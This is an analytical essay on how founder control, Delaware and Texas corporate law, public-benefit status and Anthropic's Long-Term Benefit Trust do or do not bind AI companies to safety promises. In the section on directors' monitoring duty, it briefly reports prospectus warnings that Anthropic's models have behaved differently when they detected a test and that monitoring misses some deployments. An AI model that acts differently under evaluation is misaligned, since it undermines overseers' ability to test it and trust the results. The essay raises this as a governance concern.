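Shareholders who can't win a vote can still put proposals to the annual meeting. Several of the 2026 proposals at Meta and Alphabet were about AI. Most asked for reports, such as one on how the board oversees the data used to train models. All of them failed, and the founders' votes seem the natural explanation.

We can test this by removing the founders' votes. Neither company publishes its results by share class, so the calculation assumes that the founders cast all their votes against every proposal, as the boards recommended. This is very likely. At Meta, for instance, no shareholder proposal got even half as many votes as Zuckerberg holds, so he can't have cast all his votes for any of them. The Meta totals come from Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), and the percentages exclude abstentions.

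| Proposal | Company | Votes in favour | In favour without the founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of AI data use | Meta | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | Meta | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | Alphabet | 12.3% | 31% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | 9.3% | 24% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | Alphabet | 3.7% | 10% |
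| Report on water use and AI | Alphabet | 1.5% | 4% |
| One vote per share | Meta | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| One vote per share | Alphabet | 31.1% | 79% |

In the first row, 503.7 million votes were in favour and 4,446.9 million against. Zuckerberg has 3,418.9 million votes. Subtracting his votes from those against leaves 1,028.0 million against, so the 503.7 million in favour make up 32.9% of the remaining 1,531.7 million.

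*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* excludes the votes of all Class B holders, not only Page and Brin, so it reports higher support, such as 37.6% for the proposal on AI data. But on either count, all the AI proposals would still have failed without the founders' votes. Other shareholders opposed even the most popular ones by roughly two to one.

So founder control made these defeats look much heavier, but it does not explain why the proposals failed. Other shareholders voted overwhelmingly for one vote per share, so founder control does explain why the founders still have extra votes. Meta's other shareholders would also have passed, by 65% to 35%, a proposal to publish voting results by share class, which would have made this kind of estimate unnecessary.

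Outside shareholders don't seem to want the founders gone either. About 79% of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg were for keeping him on Meta's board.

These votes are limited evidence of shareholders' views on ethics. None of the AI proposals asked a company to keep a particular promise or hold back a dangerous model, and a shareholder who cares about the subject might still oppose a report that seems useless. Support also varies a lot. Investors behind a 2025 proposal about hate on Meta's platforms calculated in *Meta SEC Filing* (2026) that it had won more than 46% of the votes, excluding Zuckerberg's. A similar proposal in 2026 got about 21% on the same basis.

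Boards sometimes act before a vote. Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight. Shareholder pressure may have helped bring about the committee, but the committee met only once that year, and having it does not oblige Alphabet to keep any promise about AI.

### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

xAI kept its benefit status for at most fourteen months, from its founding in March 2023 to May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its nonprofit mission.

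xAI then became part of larger companies with the same controlling shareholder. It bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats both deals as transactions between companies "under common control". SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation. It describes its mission as making life multiplanetary and understanding the universe, but this does not bind its directors as a PBC's purpose would.

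Benefit status may never have restrained xAI much, but anyone who relied on it between May 2024 and CNBC's report in August 2025 was relying on a status xAI no longer had. Nobody outside the company had to approve the change, and the public had no warning. It is safer to check a company's current state filing than to rely on its founding announcement, which may be out of date.

### SpaceX's bylaws

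At SpaceX, a shareholder could not easily make the kind of proposal that failed at Meta and Alphabet. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, and a 2025 Texas law lets listed companies set high barriers to shareholder proposals. Under the bylaws SpaceX adopted using this law, a shareholder or group must have held 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, for at least six months. They must also ask for support from shareholders with at least 67% of the votes. Everyone other than Musk has less than 18% combined, so nobody can meet this condition without asking him.

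The same 3% threshold applies to derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually over a breach of duty by its directors. A pension fund with a $10 billion stake in SpaceX could not bring one by itself. In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, calls the derivative suit the kind that a controlled company "most predictably draws."

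A federal court has already upheld such a threshold. Jones Day's *Federal court upholds Texas's stock ownership threshold for shareholder derivative claims* (2026) describes a suit by the owner of 100 shares in Southwest Airlines, who complained to its board in April 2025 about the end of free checked bags. The Texas law took effect soon afterwards, and the board promptly adopted a 3% threshold. In March 2026 the court permanently dismissed the suit. SpaceX acknowledges in its prospectus that other courts could rule differently.

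Shareholders can also sue over their own losses, for example if a company misled them about the safety of its AI. SpaceX's bylaws don't forbid these suits, but they ban jury trials and class actions, in which many shareholders sue together. Suing alone would cost most small investors more than they had lost, so few will sue without a class action.

Manesh explains how the bylaws are meant to make the ban enforceable. They send all shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, including claims under the main federal securities fraud law, which normally only federal courts can hear. If the Business Court can't take such a claim, it goes to arbitration, where federal law strongly supports bans on class actions. SpaceX says the Business Court can hear these claims but admits that this is untested. Manesh thinks the ban is more vulnerable for claims that stay in the Business Court. SpaceX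 is the first major company to list with such a scheme under a new SEC policy on arbitration, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026), and others may copy it if it survives.

### Does founder control protect ethical choices?

The usual argument for founder control is that investors care about the next few quarters, while some projects take many years to pay off. Meta's board defends its share classes by saying that they let the company focus on the long term. In July 2026, Musk likewise told The Economist that he needed to be able to plan five to ten years ahead, according to Barchart's *Elon Musk Owns Nearly Half of SpaceX*.

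This applies fairly well to ethics. Holding back a dangerous model costs money now, and the main benefit, avoiding a disaster, won't appear in any quarterly report.

Founders with small stakes also bear little of the cost of their decisions. Suppose holding back a model lowers Meta's value by $10 billion. Zuckerberg's shares lose about $1.35 billion and everyone else's lose $8.65 billion, but he makes the decision alone. If he cares about the danger, he can act on it mostly at other shareholders' expense, but he can also take a reckless gamble mostly at their expense.

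Founder control protects whatever the founder wants to do, and a long-term plan is not necessarily ethical. In August 2026, SpaceX's shares fell after it reported more spending on AI than investors expected. Musk's control allowed him to ignore investors and keep spending, as such control is meant to, but he was using it to develop AI faster.

Founders sometimes use this freedom even when it hurts the business. In 2010, at Brin's urging, Google stopped censoring its search results in China and lost most of its search business there. This is good evidence that founder control can help, but weaker evidence that the benefit lasts, because by 2018 Google was developing a censored search engine for China. It dropped the project after protests from its employees and politicians.

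The more recent record at these companies is worse. Google deleted its weapons pledge, Meta retreated from its commitment to pause, and xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation. In each case the founders had enough votes to prevent the change, even if investors wanted it.

In early 2024, Musk wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla. *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026) quotes him describing that share as "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". At SpaceX, he has more than three times that share of the votes.

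A founder's control can also outlast their good intentions or pass to someone else. SpaceX warns investors that if Musk sold enough of his Class B shares, another Class B holder could gain control of the board. A promise that depended on the founder's character would then depend on the new holder's, and outside shareholders would have no say in who that was.

### What the research on unequal votes measures

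Finance researchers have studied companies whose shares carry unequal votes for decades, mainly to find out whether they are good investments. In Jay Ritter's data, as Lichtenberg reports them, technology companies that have listed since 1980 with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

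Unequal votes may not have caused the higher returns. Founders of the most promising companies have the most bargaining power, so they can insist on extra votes when other founders can't. Three years is also a short time to judge a structure that may last for the founder's whole life.

Studies that follow companies for longer are less favourable. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, found that companies with unequal votes were worth more than similar companies when they listed, but that on average this premium disappeared within six to nine years. In a 2018 speech, Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported that seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent unequal votes traded at a significant discount to those whose unequal votes expire after a fixed time. One plausible explanation is that a founder's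 vision is most valuable early on, while being unable to remove the founder does more harm as the company ages.

Findings like these are the main argument for a sunset clause, a time limit after which all shares get equal votes. Seven years is a common proposal, and the investors who want equal votes at Alphabet suggest phasing out the extra votes there over the same period. If seven-year limits had applied from each company's IPO, Google's founders would have lost their extra votes in 2011 and Zuckerberg his in 2019.

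These studies all measure returns and company value. A company could do well on both by breaking a promise that is expensive to keep, and none of the studies compares how often founders and other chief executives keep their promises. A time limit would make founders easier to remove, but it would give that power to the same shareholders who voted two to one against a report on AI data.

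## Read the directors' duties

A founder with most of the votes can choose the directors, but those directors owe their fiduciary duty to the company and all its shareholders. Shareholders can sue directors who breach this duty, so it might help to enforce an ethical promise. It might also give directors an excuse to break one, if the law obliges them to put profit first. In the case of the rival's dangerous model, would the law let the board hold back its own model at a cost of billions, and could anyone make it do so?

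The duties of directors at Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company depend mainly on the law of Delaware, where both are incorporated. Judges of the Court of Chancery decide most disputes about directors' duties there, without juries.

### Whether directors must maximise profit

The claim that directors must run a company primarily for its shareholders' profit usually rests on *Dodge v. Ford*, a Michigan case from 1919. Henry Ford owned 58% of Ford Motor Company, which had far more cash than it needed. In 1916 he stopped its special dividends, saying he wanted to cut the price of his cars, build a huge new plant and employ more people. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the company and could use the dividends for the car business they had started, sued. Michigan's Supreme Court held that a business corporation is "organized and carried on primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and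 ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it noted that "judges are not business experts" and let Ford build the plant.

The closest Delaware case is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website that gave away most of its classified advertisements. eBay owned 28% of it and had launched a competing site. To keep eBay from changing craigslist's culture, the two men adopted a poison pill, which makes it prohibitively expensive for a shareholder to increase their stake. The court cancelled it. The judge wrote that directors of a for-profit company have to act "to promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders". He didn't order craigslist to start charging for advertisements, which eBay hadn't requested.

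The duty is strictest when a company is for sale. In *Revlon* (1986), the cosmetics company's board favoured one bidder partly because that bidder had promised to protect Revlon's lenders. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that once the sale had become inevitable, the directors had to get shareholders the best price and couldn't accept less to benefit anyone else.

Unless the company is being sold, Delaware courts normally apply the business judgment rule. They presume that directors acted on reasonable information, in good faith and for the company's benefit, and they don't ask whether the decision was a good one. A shareholder can overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that most of the directors had a personal interest in the decision or were grossly negligent, which here means close to reckless.

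An Illinois case from 1968 shows how much freedom this gives directors. The Chicago Cubs were losing money, and a shareholder sued because the club refused to install lights and play at night, though every other major league baseball team did so. He claimed that Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the club, cared more about the neighbourhood around the stadium than about profit. The judges dismissed the suit, reasoning that a decline in the neighbourhood might hurt the club too. The Cubs played no night games at home until 1988.

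The claim that directors must maximise profit is true of the goal they must serve in an ordinary Delaware company, but false if it means that a court will make the company take the most profitable course. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery repeated an earlier statement that "stockholders' best interest must always, within legal limits, be the end". Directors can help other people only as a means to that end. Courts will enforce that goal in a sale, and sometimes when controlling shareholders more or less admit to pursuing something else, as Ford and the owners of craigslist did.

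An ordinary company's board could therefore hold back the dangerous model. It would only need to say, plausibly, that a disaster could bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers' trust. If a company says its duty to shareholders forced it to release such a model, the real cause is probably pressure from investors, not a legal obligation. But the same rule also protects a board that releases the model, so the rule allows directors to keep a promise but doesn't require them to.

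### Harm to people outside the company

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to use shareholders' interests as a reason for restraint. Most big investors own a little of nearly every large company. If Meta makes money in a way that damages the rest of the economy, he argued, these investors lose more on their other shares than they gain on Meta, so Meta's directors breach their duty to them.

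Suppose a release would add $1 billion to a developer's value but cost other listed companies $5 billion, for example through cyberattacks. A fund that owns 1% of every company gains $10 million on the developer and loses $50 million on the others. A founder who owns 13.5% of the developer and nothing else gains $135 million. Under McRitchie's theory, directors would have to count the fund's $50 million loss.

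In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Judge Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, ruling that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of everything else in their portfolios. He thought this so basic that no Delaware court had felt the need to say it. He recognised the underlying problem, which economists call an externality. For example, a factory's owners keep all the profit from a cheaper, dirtier process while the neighbours suffer most of the harm. But he pointed to other remedies, such as regulation and taxes, and noted that a company could write a wider duty into its charter.

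CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) calls the result "hardly a surprise", but warns that the opinion's broad phrasing could cast doubt on boards' freedom to reduce such harms voluntarily. The business judgment rule should still protect boards that can point to some benefit to the company.

Even if McRitchie had won, directors would have had to protect only diversified investors' money. Harm to people who own no shares would have counted only when it also reduced the value of other companies.

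### The duty to watch for lawbreaking

Directors have less freedom over legal compliance. They can't choose to break the law for profit, and they must make a good-faith effort to find out whether the company is breaking it. The second duty is called the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 Delaware case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Directors breach it if they set up no system for reporting legal problems to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings.

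These suits are very hard to win, because the shareholder has to show bad faith and not just poor oversight. But some have gotten past the first stage. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, and in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors to proceed. Two years later, the Court of Chancery allowed one against Boeing's directors over the crashes of two 737 Max aircraft. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company.

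Shareholders can bring such a suit even when one person controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to defeat any shareholder proposal at Meta, but shareholders still sued him and other current and former directors and officers for letting the company violate a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator. The defendants settled for $190 million in 2025, after the trial had begun.

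The Caremark duty matters more to AI safety now than it did a few years ago, because California now requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The duty concerns legal risk, so directors who knowingly allowed a dangerous but legal release would probably not have breached it. Shareholders would have a much better case against a board that had no way of finding out whether its company was following its framework.

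Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) considers monitoring the weak point in Anthropic's governance. He cites several warnings from the company's prospectus: its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Having published these warnings, the directors could hardly claim later that they were unaware of the problems. They would still be safe from a Caremark claim if they had honestly tried to fix the problems and failed.

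### What changes in a public benefit corporation

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit (section 362), meaning a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on people or interests other than the shareholders. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance this benefit with the interests of the shareholders and of the people the company materially affects. It does not set a weight for any of the three, so a board that nearly always favoured profit could still say it had balanced them.

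Directors can also satisfy the duty easily. Under Section 365(b), they are deemed to have met their duties to the company and its shareholders if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A decision meets the last condition if any sensible person might approve it, even if most would not. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe this as effectively a statutory business judgment rule.

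Section 365(c) protects the directors further. Owning stock in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a director who stands to profit greatly from a release can normally still vote on it as disinterested. And unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the three interests has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. Most Delaware companies have a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for conduct that is neither in bad faith nor disloyal. A shareholder who proved a failure to balance could therefore usually hope for a court order but not damages.

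Suppose the board of a PBC hears that its new model is above the danger threshold. It studies the test results, asks its safety staff about the likely harm, considers the drawbacks of waiting and votes to release because a rival already has. A suit over how the board balanced shareholders' interests against the public benefit would almost certainly fail, as it would if the board had voted to hold the model back. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on setting up its trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the PBC form "allows" a board to pursue both together. The statute requires directors to balance the two, but "allows" better describes how the requirement works in practice.

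At least once every two years, a PBC must also send its shareholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts it measured by those standards, and its own assessment of how well it did. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this. If its board had never adopted a standard for cyberattacks, a developer could report truthfully on how many scientists use its model and leave out how often the model helped with attacks.

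Delaware has also made it easier to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) or stop being one. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required the approval of two-thirds of the voting stock for either change. The legislature removed both requirements in 2020. Now a majority is normally enough unless the charter requires more, though the board has to propose the change first. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, but they could not start the process with those votes alone, because a trust elects most of the directors.

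### Who can sue over the balance

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 sets a minimum holding. In an unlisted company, the shareholders who bring the suit must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. If V is the company's market value in dollars:

minimum holding = the smaller of 0.02 × V and 2,000,000

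The two are equal when V is $100 million, so the $2 million figure applies to any larger listed company. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in the offering (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, or roughly 0.00013% of the company at the $1.5 trillion valuation reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The number of shares falls as the price rises, and the price on the day the suit begins is the one that counts.

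Listing made a large difference here. At the same valuation, 2% of Anthropic would be worth $30 billion, 15,000 times as much. The table compares this with the minimum for derivative suits, which are brought on the company's behalf. According to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, Delaware's general rules set no minimum for these suits.

| Company | Type of suit | Smallest holding needed |
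|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware company | Derivative suit | One share |
| Anthropic, now that it is listed | Suit over the balancing duty | Shares worth $2 million |
| OpenAI, while unlisted | Suit over the balancing duty | 2% of the shares |
| SpaceX, under its Texas bylaws | Derivative suit | 3% of the voting shares, about $53 billion at the listing price |

Two million dollars is far beyond most individuals, but a pension fund, a foundation or a group of critics pooling their shares could meet the minimum. An AI safety charity that might want to sue later could buy a stake now, because a derivative suit normally requires the shareholder to have owned stock when the disputed decision was made. So at Anthropic, the main obstacle to enforcing the balance is probably section 365(b) rather than the minimum holding.

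Members of the public can't sue under these sections, however badly a decision affects them. Under section 365(b), directors have no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. So although Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, almost no one has the right to enforce it. If a PBC released a model without considering its risks, and criminals used it to shut down a hospital, the patients might have claims under other laws, but they couldn't claim that the directors had failed to balance their interests.

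### The first ruling on the duty

Delaware created PBCs in 2013, but its courts gave no direct guidance on them until *Drakes Landing* in July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. In that case, MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, was about to run short of the cash its lenders required it to hold. Two investment funds that already owned about a quarter of its stock offered emergency loans that they could convert into shares, which would raise their stake to nearly 85%. The price was initially $2.04 a share and finally $2.25, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last funding round. Shareholders with more than half the stock asked for a vote on the deal, but the company never held one.

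Some shareholders sued the three directors who had approved the deal, arguing that they should have looked harder for a better price. The judge, Nathan Cook, held that directors of a PBC have no duty to get the best price in a sale of control, because that would conflict with the duty to balance. He left open whether courts should still examine such sales more closely than ordinary decisions. He dismissed the case under section 365(b) because the shareholders had conceded that the directors had no conflict of interest, and because the company had received something of value.

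Cook also reasoned that the shareholders had to allege the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests, and their complaint was only about price. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) calls the protection "a powerful tool" for directors. Read literally, Cook's reasoning could defeat a shareholder who showed that a board had studied profits carefully and ignored public safety. Cook was not deciding such a case, and the result would be strange, so a later court may well avoid it.

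The first court to interpret the balancing duty used it to protect directors from shareholders who wanted more money. No Delaware court appears ever to have ordered a public benefit corporation to give more weight to the public.

### What PBC status would have changed at Twitter

In April 2022, Elon Musk offered about $44 billion, or $54.20 a share, for Twitter, an ordinary Delaware company. The board at first resisted with a poison pill, but agreed to sell within two weeks. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Gadinis argues that Musk's price was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him "the wrong guy to police the public square".

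That probably goes too far. Delaware boards can refuse to sell. In 2011, for example, the Court of Chancery let Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, keep its poison pill against a bidder that had pursued it for more than a year. But once Twitter's board decided on a cash sale, it could not have taken a lower offer from an owner it trusted more with public debate.

As a PBC, it could have. It could also have openly weighed the effect on users when deciding whether to sell. Another chance came that July, when Musk tried to withdraw and Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase. Technology shares were falling and shareholders expected $54.20 a share, so the directors of an ordinary company could hardly have released him from the deal for the public's sake, though a PBC's directors could at least have considered it.

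But PBC status would not have obliged the board to refuse him. Shareholders' money would still have been one of the three interests, and section 365(b) would have protected a board that chose the money after considering the other two. Users couldn't have sued. In 2022, no court had confirmed that a PBC's directors could accept less than the best price, so cautious lawyers might have told them to take the offer.

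### How listed PBCs behave

Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or soon will be. ABC News mentions three of the better known, all far smaller than Anthropic: the insurer Lemonade, the eyewear company Warby Parker and Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies.

Veeva is the most useful comparison because it listed as an ordinary company in 2013 and converted to a public benefit corporation in 2021. About 99% of the votes cast were in favour, so investors don't always resist the form. But Veeva's public benefit is to make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs. A successful software company would do both anyway, so this commitment seems unlikely to rule out any profitable decision.

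The other two, Warby Parker and Lemonade, give something away. Warby Parker helps to provide a pair of glasses to someone in need for each pair it sells, and has distributed many millions of pairs. Lemonade gives part of its leftover premiums, about $2 million a year, to charities that its customers choose. These programmes do some good, and both continued after the companies went public. They are also good advertising, and Warby Parker's began in 2010, before Delaware had PBCs, so the legal form can't be why it started.

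This is weak evidence of how a developer would act if it had to give up billions in revenue. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". To find out whether PBC status helps, researchers would need to compare PBCs with similar ordinary companies in cases where keeping a promise was expensive, but there are too few large listed PBCs to do this well.

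### Suits against controlling shareholders

A controlling shareholder also has duties to the other shareholders, mainly not to use control for private gain at their expense. In 2016 Zuckerberg proposed that Facebook, as Meta was then called, issue non-voting shares so that he could give away most of his stock and still control the company. The proposal passed because of his own votes. Other shareholders sued, and Facebook withdrew the plan at his request shortly before the trial. By then Facebook had spent more than $20 million defending the suit, according to *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (Justia).

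In March 2025 Delaware amended its corporate law in ways that made such suits harder to bring. Before then, the business judgment rule protected a controlling shareholder's deal with the company only if both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. Now either approval is normally enough, and only a deal that takes the company private needs both, as Greco and Guarnera explain. The amendments also limited the internal records that shareholders can demand, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes, so it is harder for shareholders to find out what directors knew before deciding whether to sue. The Delaware Supreme Court has since upheld the new protection for these deals, Simmerman and colleagues note.

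Judges can still review whether the committee did its job. In October 2026 the Court of Chancery blocked a plan to preserve the voting control of the two co-founders of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that shareholders had shown a reasonable chance of proving that the committee had acted to appease the founders.

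These cases can stop founders from increasing their control of a company, but only when a deal gives the founder something other shareholders don't get. When a founder has the board drop a safety promise, there is usually no such deal to challenge. If the share price rises as a result, every shareholder gains in proportion to their holding.

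## Test a mission trust: Anthropic

Courts will rarely make directors keep a safety promise, so it matters who chooses the directors. At most companies shareholders do, and they may vote out a director who holds back a profitable product. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) so that trustees with no stake in the company would choose most of its board, which should make directors less afraid of losing their seats if they put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit and public benefit when a decision would affect people far outside the company.

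### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. By the time the sale closed the next day, according to Anthropic (2026), investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. This includes extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. The table shows the five classes of stock described in the preliminary prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

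| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | One per share on general matters, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | The seven co-founders' company, the Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
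| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The trust holds the single Class T share, which fills four of the seven board seats. Classes A and F together elect the other three directors. The founders hold the single Class F share, which has a majority of that vote, so they can choose all three.

Large investments bring very little influence under this structure. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%. Both hold Class N shares, so each has less say in an ordinary shareholder vote than someone who bought one share on the stock exchange.

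Selling more stock can't dilute the founders' vote, because the charter fixes the percentage and not the number of votes. Let A be the number of votes that all the Class A shares cast and F the number that the founders' share casts. Then:

F / (F + A) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 / 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004 × A

The founders' single share carries about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 Class A votes. Anthropic sold about 1.1 billion new Class A shares in the listing, based on the numbers in *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). The founders' share immediately gained slightly more votes than that, though the founders bought nothing. Mark Zuckerberg's shares at Meta, by contrast, carry a fixed ten votes each, so he would eventually lose his majority if Meta issued enough new one-vote shares.

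The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so when they agree, they have well over 50.1% of the vote. They could give away nearly all of these shares and keep control. Lichtenberg calculates that a co-founder can part with 98% of their stock and still have a say over Class F.

If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one abstains, while 70% of Class A votes are against. Then 70% of the Class F votes also count against the merger, and it fails. Public shareholders would decide the outcome, which they can't do when a majority of founders agrees. This gives the founders a good reason to settle their differences in private.

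### How the trustees get their seats

The founders helped choose the first five trustees in 2023, but since then the trustees have chosen new ones themselves. According to Zinner, a majority of the trustees now makes each appointment, after giving advance notice to the board's nominating committee. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit.

Only one of the original five trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving at the listing. He chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The other trustees at that point were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. This turnover weakens the complaint that the founders picked their own overseers, though a body that chooses its own members may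 keep choosing people like the ones the founders first picked.

Mowshowitz makes a different complaint, that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, because none of the four current trustees has worked mainly on AI safety. The original five included Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, who left in 2024 for a US government post. The current trustees can probably tell when a chief executive is evading a question, but they would need expert advice to judge whether a test result means that a model is too dangerous to release.

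The rules also let a trustee move straight into a senior post at Anthropic, so the ban on owning stock does little for the trustees' independence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the trust in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) called it an independent body. In August he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee, but a waiting period of a few years would help protect the trust's independence.

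### What the trustees know and what they can stop

The charter gives the trustees advance notice of certain important actions, so they could ask their directors to intervene. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Both examples involve a change in who owns the company or its models. A release to customers does not, so the trustees may have no right under the charter to advance notice of one.

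The trustees have other sources of information. Kahn writes that they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, particularly about AI's risks and effects on society. They can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. Still, most of what they learn about a model comes from Anthropic, which wants to sell it, and several of them have demanding jobs elsewhere. Some outsiders have suggested that the trust hire its own technical staff, whom Anthropic couldn't dismiss.

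Accounts differ on whether the trustees can block a decision. A Wall Street Journal article from four days before the public filing (published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, Bilanz, 2026) says the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. In the prospectus, the trust has much less power, since its Class T shares elect and remove directors but carry no other vote on general shareholder matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy.

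The prospectus is the better authority, since a company can face lawsuits if its prospectus misleads investors. The two accounts may also be closer than they look, because a trust that chooses most of the board can often get a decision blocked. But the trust can act only through its directors, who don't have to follow the trustees' wishes. If the trustees think a release is reckless and their directors disagree, the trustees can only replace them, and the model may be on sale before new directors are found.

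### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. It didn't say how large, but the required majority was to rise as the trust gained more seats. Anthropic explained that the trust was an experiment and that somebody needed to be able to fix it if it went badly wrong.

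Because of this provision, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. If a few large investors could assemble the supermajority, they could take away the trustees' power once the trustees used it in a way that cost investors money.

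One commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* thought that Google and Amazon must have more power than the trust over a pause lasting months or years, since otherwise they would not have invested. Another replied that investors often accept some chance of losing everything, and that these two might have thought a long pause unlikely. The second argument is stronger, because an investment shows only that the investor expected a good return on average. But neither commenter could settle the question without the unpublished terms.

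Figures for the supermajority have circulated since then, but they describe older versions of the rules and aren't a reliable guide to the structure after the listing. The charter in force in early October 2026 contained no way for shareholders to override the trust, according to loops. It allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust and a supermajority of several other classes agreed. loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A voting agreement that the trust seemed to be party to wasn't public either, and it could in principle have limited which directors the trust could choose.

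The listing moved this power towards people inside the company. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give employees a special class of stock, which became Class E, with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The nominating committee, which includes co-founder Daniela Amodei, can send some of the trust's choices to an employee vote. Zinner notes that filling one of the trust's four board seats also requires additional approval. Mowshowitz concludes from the preliminary prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

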